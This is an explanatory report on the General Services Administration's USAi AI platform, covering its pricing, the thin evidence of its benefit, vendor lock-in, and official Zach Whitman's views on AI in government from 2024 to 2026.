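GSA announced in its April budget request that it would charge agencies for USAi from fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Until then, USAi had depended on a fund that gets money from Congress and other agencies. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that charging would let GSA meet growing demand without relying only on appropriations. Whitman said in May that his team was still asking agencies what they got out of the platform and working out how many staff it would need to support them.

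By 2 September, GSA's website gave the price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", meaning that agencies also pay for the AI they use, but it did not give an amount. In October, its *Partnerships* page still described the rates as "currently being established", and its *Buy SI* page had no figure as of 25 November. GSA may have quoted agencies prices privately, but outsiders cannot yet judge whether USAi is good value.

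At an October webinar, Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, argued that USAi is worth paying for (Bracken 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). He said GSA does "the boring work" of acquisition and testing, which saves each agency months of security approvals and trials. That should matter most to small agencies, one of which told GSA that it could not have had such tools otherwise.

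The case is weaker for an agency that has already chosen one model, because GSA also helps agencies buy directly. GSA offers 50 per cent off OpenAI's token prices until December 2028. Anthropic's discount is 40 per cent until January 2029, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

Charging for USAi also makes it look less temporary than Whitman first suggested. Six months after calling it a product for the immediate term, he said "maybe '27 is where we officially launch this thing". But he did not rule out closing it, and said GSA would be happy for agencies to move to something better.

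### Evidence of benefit

In February 2026 Whitman promised to publish the results of USAi's first six months, saying GSA owed the public "some transparency" about what the platform was doing and whether it was successful. He also said GSA had begun forming a steering committee of participating agencies, which would come before a "State of the Union" for USAi. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of either the report or the committee. The 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 fairly excuses some delay, but GSA has since started charging for the platform without publishing the results.

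In May 2026, Whitman said that the "big issue" was how to calculate agencies' return on investment, although "we know something is there". In a panel discussion covered by MeriTalk, he said of the value of giving everyone a chatbot that "fundamentally, we don't know". He said that usage varied widely between heavy and light users, which he took as a reason to pay by consumption.

GSA has published little evidence of how well its tools work. It has quoted a few anonymous users who say USAi speeds up their work, and the 2025 survey recorded similar opinions about GSAi. Neither compares people who had the tool with people who did not. Shive has described using staff ratings to rank models by type of question, which could help agencies choose between them. However, only 16 per cent of GSAi's early users rated any answers, and 82 per cent never changed the default model. If other users behave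 similarly, the rankings would rest on a small and probably unusual group.

Massimiliano Claps, a research director at the market research firm IDC, told FedTech that agencies would see meaningful gains if GSA combined USAi with training and advice. The 2025 survey is consistent with his view, since even daily users wanted guidance on specific tasks.

GSA had a good opportunity to measure the benefit of USAi while some agencies were on the waiting list. It could have timed a few common tasks, such as summarising a contract, at agencies with USAi and at similar ones without it, and asked experts to check the quality of the work. It could still make this comparison by staggering access within each new agency that joins.

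## What Whitman has said about AI in government

Whitman has discussed AI mostly on GSA's blog and podcast, at trade conferences and in short interviews with the technology press. He spoke as a federal official each time, so his statements reflect government policy at the time as well as his own opinions. Still, he repeated several positions from 2024 to 2026, under two administrations with different priorities.

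### Whether an agency should use a tool

On the GSA podcast in October 2024, Whitman described a story he had seen about people who connected several AI tools to a pair of smart glasses. The glasses identified a stranger by their face, searched the web for more about them and passed the results to the wearer. Whitman concluded that since AI could already do so much, the work now lay in the "self editing of how we apply these technologies". He thought this mattered especially in government, which has a responsibility to use AI openly and in a trustworthy way.

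The glasses are an easy example because few people would want officials to wear them. The question is harder when a tool is useful and people disagree about its risks. In August 2025, civil rights groups asked OMB to block Grok from federal work, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge gov to drop Grok* (2025). They argued that Grok's record of racist and antisemitic output did not meet the administration's own policy, which calls for truthful and nonpartisan AI. GSA announced its Grok deal the following month.

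Whitman's response to the Grok controversy was to measure the model first. Measurement can show how often a model produces hate speech, but someone still has to decide how much is acceptable. He does not appear to have said publicly what limit he would set.

### AI as help for staff

Whitman has consistently described AI as a tool that takes over routine work and leaves people in charge. In a GSA blog interview in June 2024, he said "our vision is for AI to support the functions of our people". He compared AI with email and the internet, which GSA adopted early without knowing exactly how they would help.

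That October, the podcast's host asked him whether AI's effect on the workforce was just a matter of learning a new tool, and Whitman said it was. He thought there was "too much fervor" about AI that could run whole processes with people's "hands off the wheel", and said "we're not in that space". He also argued that GSA owed its staff access to these tools for their careers, because using them was becoming normal in industry. His 2025 plan for GSA called the first goal of its AI pilots "drudge reduction".

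#### The fear of replacement

Many federal workers had reason to doubt this picture by early 2025. Thomas Shedd, the new head of GSA's Technology Transformation Services, told staff that much of the government's work could be automated, particularly finance tasks, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff ‘AI-First’ Is the Future*. In March, *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) relayed reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, had sped up GSAi's release while cutting jobs. An unnamed AI expert quoted in WIRED's *DOGE Has Deployed Its GSAi Custom Chatbot for 1,500 Federal Workers* wondered whether giving everyone AI "legitimizes more layoffs".

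Replying for GSA, an official who knew how the tool had been developed said the agency was judging it by adoption, not by hours or workers saved, according to FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*. The official also said GSA did not intend staff to use it for official decisions. Whitman said at the launch that the goal was a tool that "supports the expertise and insights of our workforce", according to GSA.

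There is no good evidence that anyone lost a job because of GSAi itself. One employee told WIRED that it was "about as good as an intern" and gave "generic and guessable answers", which would make it a poor substitute for experienced staff. But a tool that only removes routine work can still lead to job losses, because managers may decide that the remaining work needs fewer people. Whitman's description of the chatbot was probably accurate, but he does not control that decision and could not guarantee anyone's job. In August 2025 the federal chief information officer said the administration hoped AI could mitigate staffing losses, according to Nextgov/FCW.

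#### From chatbots to agents

Whitman's October 2024 remark about "hands off the wheel" was reasonable then but is now out of date. AI agents can do some long tasks from start to finish on their own. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of task leading models can complete about half the time has grown rapidly. METR tests the models mostly on software tasks and measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

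In June 2025 Whitman said GSA staff had surprised his team by asking for AI that could carry out several steps in sequence, according to *Inside GSA's AI Transformation*. His September plan gave the example of an AI system that would gather the relevant regulations for a contracting officer, check the inputs and recommend what to do, but the officer would still make the decision.

In an undated keynote published by ACT-IAC, a group that brings together government and the technology industry, Whitman said he expected staff to become familiar with AI, then adopt it, then use it to improve their existing workflows. The next step would be to rethink those workflows "with AI first in mind". In July 2026, he joined a panel at which technology leaders argued for using AI to fix broken systems rather than as a "band-aid", FedScoop reported.

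Redesigning a process around AI can remove drudgery and also change which jobs the process needs. By April 2026, a notice for Nextgov/FCW's *When AI Takes Action* was telling agencies to prepare for software that makes conditional decisions and acts across several systems. In 2024 people stayed in charge partly because AI could not work without them, but agencies now have to choose to keep them there. The rules on human review therefore matter much more than they did when Whitman first made the point.

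### Data that people and AI can both read

Whitman argues that AI gives agencies a reason to do the dull work of explaining their data. On the podcast, he complained about datasets full of jargon and codes whose meanings were buried in a 400-page PDF. A language model needs the same explanations as a new employee, such as what a column measures and what each code means.

Whitman used the term "humanization" for replacing obscure labels and codes in data with plain words. For example, a table of federal buildings might have a column called "OCC_ST" with the value 3, which neither a newcomer nor a model can do much with. Both can use it if GSA renames the column "occupancy status" and replaces the 3 with "vacant". Whitman was cheerful about his motives. He had wanted to make data usable for people since before he worked at the Census Bureau, and he would use language models to achieve that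 if he had to.

At a conference in 2025, soon after GSAi's release, Whitman called AI a "Trojan horse" for better metadata, the descriptions that explain what data means. According to GovCIO Media & Research, he said that putting an AI system in front of poor data soon exposes the data's faults. He also told the audience that senior people at GSA were now keen to talk about metadata, and MeriTalk quoted him calling this a "happy little accident".

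#### The 2024 hackathon

GSA tested a public version of the idea on 31 July 2024, at a one-day competition in Washington, Atlanta and New York. It asked how agencies should design websites if AI was one of the users, according to its event page, *Federal AI Hackathon*. Lewis (2024), in *GSA AI-themed hackathon reimagines user experience for federal websites*, reports that more than 250 people signed up. They worked on five federal sites for a share of $10,000.

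Whitman later explained the reasoning on the podcast, saying that someone who asks ChatGPT a question may get an answer and never visit the agency's website. He compared this with the rise of Google, when people redesigned their sites to suit its algorithm. He said agencies might now need to write their pages differently or build new APIs for language models.

In Government Executive's *Hackathon imagines federal agency websites enhanced by artificial intelligence* (2024), Whitman gave an example of how a language model could present an unofficial number as official. A local business lists its town's population on its website, and the model repeats that number as if it were official because it associates population figures with the Census Bureau.

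The winning entries would mostly help people who had already reached a government site. First prize went to an AI search engine for the National Science Foundation's database of awards, second to an assistant that summarised Agriculture Department articles, and third to a chat interface for census data. These tools would do less for someone who stayed in ChatGPT, the case Whitman was worried about.

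That case also shows the main weakness in his position. The Census Bureau already publishes its population figures, yet a model could still repeat the wrong one. Clear labels make the right figure easier to find and use, but the company that builds a chatbot decides how the chatbot picks its sources. Whitman's approach should therefore work best inside government, where an agency can connect a model directly to its own records.

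### Learning from use and staying free to switch

About three months after USAi's launch, Whitman said agencies had long depended on vendors to explain what AI was good for. He preferred "practical, hands-on data" from agencies' own staff, FedScoop reported. He argued that an agency without such data could go into "blind corners" and waste a lot of time.

He wants agencies to measure the quality of answers as well. At the 2025 conference he said GSA could test how well each model answered questions about procurement, then decide whether it was suitable or needed more work, instead of telling staff "buyer beware, you better double check your facts". This is a sensible aim, but staff would still need to check important answers, even from a model that scored well on average.

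Whitman argues for switching products because they change quickly. In August 2025 he said that every week brought a new model that might outperform the others, according to FedScoop. An agency tied to one supplier would miss those improvements. In February 2026 he told Nextgov/FCW that the point was to choose the right thing and make sure "you're not beholden to that thing".

GSA's discount deals work against this. Whitman described them in January 2026 as a way for agencies with little experience of AI to try it on low-risk tasks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026). He worried that buyers would otherwise see AI as too unusual and delay buying it. But many of the deals expire, and GSA's purchasing officials hoped they would lead to lasting partnerships. An agency that builds its daily work around a cheap product may find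 it hard to leave when the price rises. USAi makes it easier to change models, but it does not retrain staff or rebuild processes designed around one company's tools.

Knowing how people use AI also does not show whether it helps them. In May 2026, Whitman spoke of "a lot of success so far in terms of general adoption", although GSA still could not calculate agencies' return on investment, FedScoop reported. Adoption is worth knowing about, but people can use a tool often because their managers encourage it or because it is free.

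### GSA as example and supplier

Whitman has wanted other agencies to follow GSA's example. In a January 2025 interview on the GSA blog, he said he was proud that its approach to data had "set a precedent". Later that year he said GSA should be a "benchmark for what good acquisition looks like" and make its work available to others. He also admired a language model that Energy Department laboratories had built for scientists, and asked how agencies could share tools like it.

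Whitman's main argument for releasing GSAi more widely is that it could save money by removing the need for some separate AI contracts, as he told reporters in July 2025. Another federal AI official told FedScoop that security and protecting each agency's data were potential concerns. Whitman's plan to give every agency an isolated copy partly addresses these concerns, since one agency could not simply look into another's. GSA would still run the infrastructure for all of them, so a serious failure there could affect many agencies.

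Shared testing carries a similar risk. If GSA misjudges a model, agencies that rely on its judgment will repeat the mistake. Whitman accepts that agencies can succeed with AI outside USAi, which makes his position easier to defend, provided agencies keep enough expertise to recognise a better product.

He has also said he wants a "level playing field" for AI companies, including new ones that have not thought of selling to government. USAi has not achieved much of this so far. Every provider on its November 2026 API list was already a major AI company.

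### From equity and trust to adoption

Whitman's public language changed after the Trump administration took office. GSA titled its June 2024 interview with him "GSA focuses on transparent, equitable AI". On the podcast that October, he said he was "super proud" of the agency's face-matching research and talked about preventing "bias and inequitable solutions". In January 2025 he still talked about "equitable data" and public trust.

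From the spring of 2025, Whitman talked more about access to the best tools, faster purchasing and adoption. GSA's publicity also changed. *AI in action* (2025) presented USAi as a quick response to the President's AI Action Plan and stressed that agencies could "test drive" models at no up-front cost.

The change was mainly one of emphasis. Whitman already cared about speed under Biden, and said in the January 2025 interview that the goal had "always been" to cut the time it took to experiment. His September 2025 plan, written under Trump, still promised safeguards for "security, privacy, and equity" and included studies of algorithmic bias. At the 2025 conference he said that safety, transparency and ethical use had remained priorities across both administrations.

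The change in Whitman's public statements isn't good evidence that he changed his mind, because federal policy changed too. Officials under Biden worked to an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and the memorandum that replaced Biden's rules had "accelerating" in its title. Press officers also shape such material, and the June 2024 line about "equity and accessibility" was GSA's paraphrase of Whitman. His interest in usable data is more likely to be a personal conviction, since it began before he joined GSA and lasted through both administrations.

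### Catastrophic risk

Whitman does not appear to have said in any known interview or talk whether AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. His closest remarks are about testing. In August 2025 he told FedScoop that GSA wanted to attack models "from as many angles as possible", and the outlet reported that the tests covered hate speech and resistance to attacks. His September 2025 plan proposed testing leading models jointly with the government's AI Safety Institute and its cybersecurity agency, to check for bias and see how well the models withstood deliberate attempts to make them misbehave.
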